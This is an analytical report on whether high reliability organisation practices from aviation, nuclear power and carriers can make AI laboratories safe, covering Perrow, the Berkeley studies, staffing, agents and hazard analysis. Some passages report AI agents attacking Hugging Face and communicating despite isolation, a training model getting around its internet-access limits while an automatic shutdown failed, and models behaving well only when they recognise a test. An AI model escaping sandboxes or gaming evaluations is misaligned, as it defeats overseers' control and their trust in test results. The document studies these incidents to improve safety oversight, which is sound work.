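# The limits of high reliability organisation practices for AI accident risks

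## What high reliability organisations do and why AI developers are told to copy them

A high reliability organisation (HRO) operates a hazardous technology for long periods with almost no serious accidents. Air traffic control, nuclear power stations and aircraft carrier flight decks are the usual examples. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study HROs in the 1980s, and their findings grew into advice on how people should operate dangerous machinery. AI researchers have been passing that advice on to companies that train and deploy AI since at least 2018. By September 2026, a government minister in Singapore and the head of an aviation safety foundation were also encouraging AI companies to learn from older industries.

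The advice to copy high reliability organisations assumes that good organisation can keep a dangerous technology safe. If it can, an AI company that adopts their practices can expect to gain much of their safety. The practices will help less if some technologies produce accidents however well people run them. Accident researchers had this debate about reactors and aircraft decades ago, and their vocabulary still shapes what people recommend for AI.

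### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article that holds up the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies, says the meltdown followed a "relatively minor cooling malfunction". Several small things had gone wrong together. For example, a yellow maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the valve positions in the emergency feedwater lines, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed.

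Perrow thought that some technologies would always produce such combinations, and he identified them by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault spreads along a visible path. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can go unfixed for a month without harm. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system a few small faults will sooner or later combine in a way no one foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called this a normal accident, meaning that it is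 inherent in the system, though not necessarily frequent, and that better operators cannot eliminate it. Extra safety devices cannot eliminate it either, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also argued that better organisation could not make such systems safe. Complex interactions require decentralised control, because the people closest to the trouble need freedom to work out what is happening, but tight coupling requires centralised control, because there is no time for discussion and everyone must carry out a drilled response. He held that an organisation cannot do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

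### The Berkeley field studies

Perrow had asked why accidents happen, and the Berkeley group asked instead how some organisations seemed to avoid them. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s and that Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. She says they were motivated by a run of catastrophes with organisational causes, such as the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, whereas *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes the programme as partly a reaction to Perrow. The researchers went to air traffic control centres, two US Navy aircraft carriers and an electric utility, and observed how people there avoided disaster in their daily work.

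La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the record in their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. Air traffic controllers had handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year, and for five years no two aircraft under positive radar control (where controllers direct each flight by radar) had collided in the air. The carriers had completed more than 16,000 landings in six months without a deck accident. When crews moved parked aircraft around the crowded deck, aircraft touched in about 1 of every 7,000 moves.

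Some of these numbers are stronger evidence of safety than others. Suppose that each operation has the same small chance p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n operations in a row without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a clean run of n operations rules out, at 95% confidence, any accident rate above roughly 3/n. For the controllers, n is at least 375 million, which puts the collision rate below about 1 in 125 million handlings. For the carrier landings, the ceiling is only about 1 in 5,300. That is still impressive for landings on a moving deck, but it is a much weaker guarantee than "no accidents" suggests.

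La Porte and Consolini found that the same carrier crew could be centralised at some times and decentralised at others, even though Perrow had argued that no organisation could be both at once. In quiet periods, the crews followed rank and the rule book. When the tempo rose, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant skill and was closest to the problem, sometimes a junior sailor. In an emergency, everyone switched to roles they had rehearsed many times.

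The Berkeley studies prove less than the later management literature tends to assume. The researchers chose their sites because the sites had good records, and they had no comparison group of organisations that followed the same practices and failed anyway. Perrow's chart of technologies also placed airways and power grids among the tightly coupled but fairly linear systems, where he did not expect normal accidents. And no number of safe years can disprove a claim that an accident must happen eventually. The studies do establish that people ran hazardous, fast-moving operations at full pace for years with hardly any serious accidents, and that they worked very hard at it. It is useful to know that this is possible, but the studies don't show which of the practices were responsible.

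### Trials without errors

Most organisations learn by trial and error. A shop tries a new supplier, loses some money and goes back to the old one. La Porte and Consolini pointed out that an HRO cannot learn its most important lessons this way, because a major failure would do more harm than the lesson is worth. It needs "trials without errors", so its members learn from errors too small to hurt anyone, from rehearsals, and from thinking through a failure before it happens. The scraped wing on the carrier deck is useful because it does little damage, happens often enough to study, and resembles the early stages of something worse.

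Small errors teach people about large ones only if the two have causes in common, and somebody has to know enough about the technology to tell. Aviation gained that knowledge through accidents. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* and urges AI companies not to wait for a catastrophe of their own. The first international air rules go back to the Paris Convention of 1919, so when the Berkeley researchers began studying air traffic controllers, the controllers could draw on lessons from more than sixty years of crashes. Aviation learnt from errors for a long time before it could run trials without them, and AI companies hope to skip that period.

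### The five principles

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the field studies into five principles, which most later advice repeats. Dietterich's summary lists practices for each.

- Preoccupation with failure. People in an HRO assume that the technology can fail in ways that they have not seen yet. They study every known failure and every near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), and they treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough.
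- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. An odd event usually has a comfortable explanation, and an HRO makes sure that somebody disputes it. It holds frequent adversarial reviews, hires people with unusual training and rotates staff between jobs.
- Sensitivity to operations. At every moment a small group of people keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing. They check whether its known inputs account for its behaviour or whether something else might be at work.
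- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise being surprised. They rehearse putting together a scratch team for a problem that nobody has met before, and they practise combining familiar procedures in unfamiliar ways.
- Deference to expertise. The person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever that person's rank. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly goes round the whole organisation in the hope that it reaches someone who recognises it. The 1999 list has the less friendly name "under-specification of structures" for this.

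The five principles do not come naturally to a busy organisation. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a short guide from the Finnish transport agency, describes them as lessons from a continuing "struggle for alertness". It advises readers to assume that each day will be a bad day, but acknowledges that people find this state of mind hard to keep up.

The principles are mostly about attention and authority and hardly mention equipment, so they are as easy to apply in a hospital or a software company as on a ship. But each of them depends on an assumption about the equipment. For example, the small group with the detailed picture can compare inputs with behaviour only if it has some idea of what behaviour the inputs should produce.

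### How the advice reached AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied the principles to AI in a short note and drew three lessons. He started from the observation that every deployed AI system has a human organisation behind it, so the people and the machine have to be reliable together.

One recommendation is that engineers should build the five principles into the AI systems themselves. A system should monitor its own behaviour, its human team and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. It should also take particular care to avoid bad outcomes, and Dietterich cites a technique for this that minimises the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases instead of over all cases. Finally, the system should estimate what it and each of its operators are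 good at, and send each problem to the right person.

Dietterich's next lesson is that AI should not be deployed where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales had used at 15 public events. It identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of alerts were wrong. He thought a police force could tolerate this error rate if officers checked every alert and kept the watch list accurate. But an officer with a body camera who faces someone believed to be armed has no time to check an alert, and Dietterich could not imagine an organisation that would make face recognition safe in that situation.

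Dietterich's remaining lesson is that AI systems should monitor the human organisation for failings such as overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and should have the power to halt operations when they detect them. On an aircraft carrier, the crew has the power to stop operations, and the navy has trained and tested the crew's judgement. Giving that power to a learned system makes sense only if its judgement deserves the same trust.

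His cases all involve organisations that use a finished product. Citing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, he mentions that the US Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. A cruiser's crew does not redesign the Aegis defence system between voyages, but a frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, does roughly that. The trained model is the laboratory's technical core, the production technology around which everything else is organised, and the laboratory is always working on the next one.

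*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) brought Perrow and the HRO literature into an agenda for research on existential risk. It suggested only that someone might one day turn the HRO theories into quantitative principles for groups of people who hand tasks to one or more AI systems.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made the fullest early case for the practices in 2023, in a survey of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Their chapter on organisational accidents opens with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It also describes an accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, someone mistakenly flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model the wrong way. Nobody stopped the run, and overnight the model learnt to produce hateful and sexually explicit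 text. This was an ordinary mistake, and a second reader for code changes, an alarm on the output or a person on night watch might have caught it. All three remedies would be familiar to a naval officer. Cases like this are evidence that the older practices have something to offer AI.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend the HRO habits, along with response plans, staged releases, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board. But they add that the practices are "not a panacea" and that organisations must go beyond them to deal with the novel risks of AI. They do not work out what to add to each principle. Most of the other measures they recommend come from finance, medicine and computer security, which are also older industries.

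### The debate in 2026

Writers on AI safety have since taken the advice in different directions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) answers the complaint that learned systems are too unreliable for HRO methods. It cites Roberts (1990) for the point that an organisation can sometimes sustain strong safety with unreliable components if its members actively manage the limitations. This fairly rebuts the idea that HROs need perfect machines, but it applies to known limitations, and with AI the worry is often about limitations that nobody has found. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) extends the principles from operations to research. Its proposed code for researchers invites outsiders to audit and attack safety claims, and asks for evidence that a danger is absent, not just a failure to find one.

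Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Their title borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for gradually accepting warning signs because nothing bad has yet followed from them. They compare *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI companies face the same structural pressures as the organisations behind those disasters, however capable the models become. They warn that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. If they are right, a company that copies an HRO's procedures may gain little of its alertness.

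Press discussion has moved from single companies to the industry as a whole, usually with nuclear power as the model. The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, after Three Mile Island, so that experts from each company would inspect the others. The companies acted out of self-interest, because one plant's failure hurt every operator. Live Science reports that public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), credits the institute with nearly five decades of safer and more profitable reactors, though its author sits on the institute's independent advisory board and so may be biased in its favour. The piece also acknowledges obstacles to copying the model. It argues that review by people who do not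 know what they are looking at "can be worse than nothing", that AI companies will not want to lend out their best engineers, and that firms regulate themselves mainly when they fear that a government will otherwise do it for them. The author doubts that AI companies have that fear at present.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote on 17 September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. The Straits Times also quotes Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, who expects AI to make in a short time the progress that took aviation most of a century, because "we already know what the destination looks like". The destination he has in mind is safety assurance that outsiders can verify and countries trust. That may well be the right goal for the institutions, but it is unclear whether anyone yet knows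 what a verifier of a learned system should measure.

### Three suspected gaps

Even supporters of the analogy warn about its limits. Live Science notes that inspectors can count nuclear material more easily than algorithms, and that a reactor is harder to hide from them than a file of model weights. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside raise more fundamental reservations about the daily work of the organisation itself, which has to deal with new kinds of failure, opaque systems and fast change.

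Preoccupation with failure is harder to apply to new kinds of failure. HRO members do expect surprises, but they prepare for them by studying smaller failures that resemble the disaster they fear. A learned system can have a flaw that causes no visible smaller failures. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, seemed almost unbeatable until researchers deliberately attacked it and found a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Its ordinary games had shown no sign of this weakness.

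The opacity of AI models makes sensitivity to operations harder to achieve. Engineers built reactors on settled physical theory and tested the components to extremes, so an operator who sees a strange reading can reason back towards a cause. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI models, and even their makers often cannot explain why a design choice worked. A watch team can still log what a model does, but it will have more trouble telling whether the behaviour follows from the known inputs, which the watch team on an aircraft carrier checks all day.

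Fast change weakens the kind of evidence that made HROs famous. The ceiling of 3/n holds only while the n operations are trials of the same thing. Controllers could add one year's handlings to the next because radar, aircraft and procedures changed slowly. A laboratory that replaces its model cannot simply carry over the old count, so after 16,000 uneventful tasks with one model, the n for its successor may be close to zero. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside note that new abilities can appear abruptly during training, without anyone having predicted them.

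## Checking whether an AI laboratory meets the conditions these practices depend on

La Porte and Consolini described both good habits and favourable conditions in the organisations they studied. The people on the aircraft carriers and in the air traffic control centres understood their technology well, and it changed slowly. They were highly trained and agreed on their mission. They had relatively abundant resources, which paid for constant training and spare capacity, and outsiders pressed them hard to avoid accidents. An AI laboratory could copy many of the habits within months, but it cannot create these conditions as quickly, and the habits may achieve much less without them.

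### A technology that people understand

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, MIT safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) quote La Porte and Consolini's claim that HROs make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The engineers think this passage undermines much of the advice that people have drawn from the field studies. If staff know almost everything about the technology, ordinary safety engineering can already reduce the risk. Engineers most need help with systems they only partly understand, and the Berkeley researchers did not study any.

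Their example of such a system is the space shuttle. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off its external fuel tank during launch, but they did not fully understand the problem and every attempt to fix it had failed. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of which had backups. At any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing flights to continue despite an unresolved potential problem.

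Dulac and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say that HROs have "perfect knowledge". La Porte and Consolini wrote "nearly full", and added that HRO staff worry about being lulled into thinking they have prepared for everything. But a frontier laboratory is still more like the shuttle programme than a flight deck, because it has to decide whether to go ahead while important technical questions remain open.

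### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages the risks of advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees.

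Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* explains that the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson argues that this method guarantees some failures, and that each failure can do more harm as the models become more capable. If a failure is irreversible, the company will not get another chance to fix it. La Porte and Consolini made the same argument when they said that an HRO needs trials without errors.

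Robinson supports this with incidents that the companies themselves disclosed. In the summer, OpenAI mistakenly let loose a group of agents (AI models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools), and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then improved its security. Later, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson also notes that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had accidentally disabled some of its own safeguards through wrong settings, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. He blames such mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people at the laboratories work.

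In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI had also just shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed its safety tests. The shelved launch is the best evidence on OpenAI's side, because cancelling a launch costs money and is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than a statement is.

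Robinson is one former employee, and his essay gives examples rather than rates, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI makes more mistakes than a nuclear operator would with a technology this new. Still, he was well placed to compare the company's safety documents with its conduct. He and OpenAI largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether a company can work at this pace and still take enough care.

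Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him asking for two changes. The first is for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he means the redundant safeguards and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports. The second is new science to ensure that more capable models will make safe choices when nobody is watching, which he wants before anyone builds systems much more capable than today's.

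The second request shows a limit to what the first can achieve. Robinson worries about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently after release. Reactor operators do not face this problem when they test a valve, so nuclear experts have no ready method for dealing with it. An experienced operator could have told OpenAI to test the automatic shutdown before relying on it, but would not have known whether a good test score would predict the model's behaviour elsewhere.

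### How many people work on safety

HROs spend heavily on training, spare capacity and people whose job is to watch. What AI laboratories spend on these is hard to find out. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked four of them how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so she asked the London firm Glass.ai for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources and, according to the column in Mint, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

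The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai counted generously, including people with vague job titles, temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). But it must have missed staff whose work leaves no public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the numbers were too low, but none gave its own figures. xAI did not respond. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, their share would still be below 7%.

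Anthropic, which Glass.ai had credited with 119 safety staff, made a better objection, that it embeds safety work in all its key teams instead of keeping it in one department. HROs also spread responsibility for safety in this way. Every sailor on a carrier's deck has to watch for danger, so a count of people with "safety" in their job title would miss nearly all of them. The Berkeley studies also give no minimum share of safety staff, so the 3.4% figure alone is not enough to show that the laboratories have too few.

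A laboratory can also easily claim that its safety work is embedded, which is hard to check. An auditor could ask how many people have the authority to stop a training run, how often they have used it, and how many hours the product teams spent on safety reviews before the last launch. Safety researchers also need computing power to test large models. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for safety research in 2023, when it set up its "Superalignment" team, but the team was disbanded within a year. An auditor needs records of the resources a company actually delivered.

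### Agents as part of the workforce

Headcounts also leave out AI models, which do a growing share of the work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But the increase is large enough to matter for a theory of safety that depends on how people behave at work.

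A sailor on a flight deck becomes reliable partly by joining a crew. Older sailors correct him, he remembers the wing that someone scraped last month, and he can be hurt if the deck is badly run. An AI agent usually starts a task with no memory of the previous one unless someone has supplied notes, and it does not pick up a team's habits by working alongside people for a year. So a laboratory might run excellent safety training for its employees and still have a quarter of its research done by agents that did not receive it.

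A laboratory can try to train the habits into the model instead. Anthropic gives Claude a "Constitution", an 84-page set of moral guidelines that include respecting people's rights and not helping anyone to violate them. This approach has one advantage over naval training in that a successful change reaches every copy of the model at once. But so does a mistake, and the laboratory needs some way to find out whether the training worked. If the model can recognise tests, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than a petty officer gets from months of watching a new recruit.

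An auditor should examine AI agents separately from staff. The laboratory should be able to list the jobs agents do, the person responsible for each job, and the actions an agent can take before that person sees them. It should also show that an agent can raise a concern and that somebody reads it, because an HRO's rule that anyone may stop operations is of little use if the agents doing the work cannot invoke it.

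### Outside pressure and a table for checking the conditions

Air traffic controllers work under constant scrutiny because a collision is public, kills people at once and leads to an investigation. AI companies in the United States face much less regular pressure. After a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, their executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. President Trump strongly opposes regulation and calls the claim that AI is dangerous a "hoax", according to The Straits Times. Meta has set up four political action committees to fight AI regulation by US states and plans to spend $65 million in 2026, Platformer reports.

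AI companies also face some pressure to operate safely. A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend what responsibility the federal government should take for AI. Companies can also be sued. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive a distraction. But in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also points to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, and says that unsafe laboratories would have to shut down. Public resignations add pressure too, but a company cannot rely on them as a safety system.

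The table below turns the five conditions into questions for a laboratory. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an auditor would have to collect the same kinds of evidence for any other company.

| Condition | What to ask | Evidence that laboratories meet it | Evidence that they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood, stable technical core | Can staff predict the model's behaviour in situations they have not tested? How much changed since the last model? | Constantin reports more outside testing and better live monitoring at OpenAI. Both help staff to observe behaviour, though not necessarily to predict it. | In The Indian Express, Robinson warns that capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to align AI with human values. |
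| Agreed goals | When did safety last delay a launch, who made the decision, and what did it cost? | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests. | Robinson resigned over the pace of launches. Infobae reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic saying neither company acts responsibly. |
| Relatively abundant resources | How many people, hours and computers did safety work receive, compared with the plan? | Anthropic says that people throughout its key teams work on reducing risk. | Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, and Mint could get no official figures. |
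| Strong outside pressure for safety | Who outside the company can impose a cost on it for unsafe conduct, even before an accident? | Globes reports that a White House task force will make recommendations within 120 days. | The Straits Times describes self-regulation and a president opposed to rules. |
| Trained staff who share the mission | Who carries lessons from one project to the next? Which jobs do agents do, and who answers for them? | Some employees raise concerns publicly. Anthropic trains Claude on written guidelines. | Mint reports the exit of OpenAI's safety chief and the dismissal of three researchers. Agents do a growing share of the work. |

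A laboratory can adopt HRO practices without a perfect answer in every row. Logging near misses, for example, is worthwhile even in a company with divided goals. But an auditor can use a bad answer to identify which practice to distrust. If staff cannot predict the model's behaviour, the absence of visible problems is weak evidence that all is well. If nobody can name a launch that was delayed for safety, staff may have a formal right to halt work that they cannot use in practice.

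The row on goals deserves particular suspicion, because almost every company will claim to pass. Dulac and colleagues point out that the Berkeley researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when the crews' main aim was to launch and land aircraft safely and they could cancel flights in bad weather without much loss. Most organisations have a main aim other than safety, and their managers have to trade the two against each other. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA's managers were still saying that safety came first while the agency gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to the launch that would effectively complete the International Space Station.

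Dulac and colleagues argue less convincingly that combat makes carriers less reliable. They found no statistics comparing accident rates in war and peace, and one of their two examples is the *Vincennes*, a cruiser that shot down an airliner. Their point about incentives holds without that evidence, because a laboratory racing its competitors has to choose between speed and caution far more often than a carrier on a training exercise.

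### Loose coupling in air traffic control and among AI agents

Dulac and colleagues mainly argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, which is a matter of equipment and procedures more than attitudes. The designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and they tightly limited what passes between them, such as the handover of an aircraft from one controller to the next. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, so someone can correct a mistake before it causes an accident. Different kinds of flight use different parts of the airspace, and aircraft carry a collision warning device, TCAS, as further protection.

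Aircraft carriers have some of the same slack, at least in peacetime, because crews can delay planes or send them elsewhere. Perrow already classed airways as fairly linear. If Dulac and colleagues are right, airways are also loosely coupled, so their good record does not count against his theory. An organisation with an equally good culture but no slack might have a much worse record.

Design and culture are harder to separate than this argument implies. Controllers have to keep aircraft apart hour after hour, while airlines would like more flights, and a careless organisation would erode the margin that the designers gave it. The Berkeley researchers only saw the design and the culture together, so their studies cannot show how much each contributed. The studies still give a laboratory good reason to copy both.

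Several features of air traffic control have plausible equivalents for AI agents:

- Sectors. Each agent gets its own files, passwords and network, so a mistake in one task does not spread to the others.
- Controlled handovers. Agents pass results to each other only through a narrow channel, in a format that a person or a simple program can check.
- Separation. The laboratory holds each irreversible action, such as deleting data or sending a message to an outsider, long enough for someone to cancel it.
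- Reserved airspace. Dangerous tests run on machines with no connection to the internet or to the company's products.
- An independent warning device. A separate system stops the agent when it crosses a limit, without waiting for an employee to read an alert.

The last item would have helped in the incident Robinson describes, where the alert reached people but the automatic shutdown failed. None of these measures requires a theory of deep learning, which makes them attractive to a company that cannot predict how its models will behave.

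Capable AI agents may find a route through the barriers between them that the designers overlooked, whereas aircraft do not search for gaps in the boundary between two air traffic control sectors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' behaviour tightly coupled a system that the company had designed to be loosely coupled.

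Agents that run on the same model also share its flaws, even if they never exchange a message. A kind of document that misleads the model can mislead every copy on the same day, in separate sectors. Isolating agents stops a failure from spreading, but the same failure can still start in many places, so a laboratory would also have to vary the models or the checks.

Slack also slows work. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people build tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work more efficiently. If an agent's task has 50 steps in a row and the laboratory holds each one for an hour, the task takes just over two days longer. The sensible compromise is to delay only the irreversible steps, which someone must first identify.

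Robinson and Dulac and colleagues both want AI or other hazardous technology to be engineered more carefully, but they disagree about how. Robinson emphasises layers of redundancy, whereas Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe and prefer to remove the hazard. Added safety features can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. For an AI agent, removing the hazard might mean withholding the password to the production system, whereas redundancy would mean giving it the password and adding three monitors. If the agent can do its job without the password, withholding it is cheaper and easier to verify.

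### Evidence that the practices cause reliability

The Berkeley studies had no comparison group, so a practice that does nothing for safety could still have appeared at every site. Suppose that 80% of hazardous organisations hold frequent drills and that drills make no difference to safety. A researcher who visits three organisations with clean records would then find frequent drills at all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

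The definition of an HRO adds to the difficulty. Roberts proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that nearly every hazardous organisation passes this test, because one can imagine a catastrophe in every second of its work. They would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over the same period. By that measure, carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

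Hospitals offer a better test, because many of them adopted HRO ideas after the theory existed. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething and colleagues, 2012) describes a programme at a large children's hospital in Cincinnati. The hospital trained staff to prevent errors, reorganised how it managed safety, changed how it analysed the causes of accidents, publicised the lessons and made specific changes in high-risk areas. The researchers then counted serious safety events, which are roughly departures from expected practice that seriously harm a patient.

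The rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 events per 10,000 adjusted patient-days, a measure that allows for the hospital's volume of work. The average gap between events grew from 19.4 days to 55.2. This fall of two thirds was a large improvement, though it missed the hospital's target of an 80% cut within four years. Staff survey results on safety culture got worse in the first year before they improved, which may reassure a laboratory whose own programme starts badly.

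The study has obvious weaknesses. It compares one hospital before and after the programme, with no comparison hospital. The programme changed many things at once, so nobody can say which change helped. The hospital's own staff judged which events counted as serious and avoidable, and a programme that changes how people think about errors might also change how they classify them. Muething and colleagues call for studies at several sites.

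A comparison can considerably change the conclusion about a programme's effect. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) worked with 108 intensive care units in Michigan to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, using a short list of hygiene measures and a programme to improve safety culture. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. Bion and colleagues (2013) studied a similar, later programme in England as groups of hospitals joined one after another. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But the researchers concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control across the health service, so the programme may have caused only some of it.

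The hospital evidence moderately supports the idea that organisations can adopt these practices and become safer, but it supports any particular practice much less. Hospitals can also measure safety more easily than AI laboratories, because they can count infections and injuries that happen every month. A laboratory could still improve on the Cincinnati study with little effort. It could introduce a new practice, such as having a second person read changes to training code, in a few randomly chosen teams first and compare their mistakes with those of teams that have not yet started it.

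### Reliability despite crew turnover

Critics can also demand more stability than these practices need. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that aircraft carriers operated reliably although their crews changed constantly. Many sailors were very young, officers moved to new posts every few years, and crews had to train newcomers all the time. The researchers thought the turnover might even help, because people who are always teaching have to keep explaining why they do things, and sailors who move between ships take useful lessons with them.

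High turnover alone does not show that an AI laboratory is unreliable. Robinson was a veteran at OpenAI after three and a half years, but sailors also move on quickly, and a young company with many new employees can be reliable if it trains them well. Resignations in protest, however, suggest disagreement about goals, which better training for the replacements will not settle.

The carriers could absorb new people because much else stayed the same. Long-serving petty officers kept the practical knowledge, and the equipment they knew remained in use when the crew changed, so their advice still helped new recruits. Dulac and colleagues count only a few major changes to carriers in nearly 75 years, the greatest of which came with jet aircraft. Improvements such as the angled deck and the steam catapult arrived slowly.

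When a laboratory moves its agents to a new model, it replaces all of them in one day, including the equivalent of a ship's petty officers. Its experienced employees remain, but some of what they know is about the old model. The closest substitute for the petty officers would be a small group of employees who stay through several models, record how each one failed, and test the next model for the same failures before it starts work. An auditor can ask for these employees' names and check how many still work at the laboratory.

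## Identifying hazards when there is no record of accidents to learn from

A laboratory that tests each new model for the failures of earlier models also has to anticipate failures that no model has had yet. Engineers in older industries call this hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Their best-known methods draw on decades of experience with how parts break, and nobody has that experience with frontier models.

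### Failure modes, fault trees and probabilities

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every way each part of a machine can fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole machine. For example, a relief valve on a pressure tank can stick closed, which may cause the tank to burst, or stick open, which lets the contents escape. They usually rank the failures by how bad they are, how often they happen and how hard they are to notice in time.

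To build a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose a tank bursts only if its pressure controller fails and its relief valve also sticks. If the controller fails once in 100 years, the valve sticks 1 time in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, the tank will burst about once in 100,000 years. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts combine many such calculations to estimate how often a whole plant will have each kind of accident.

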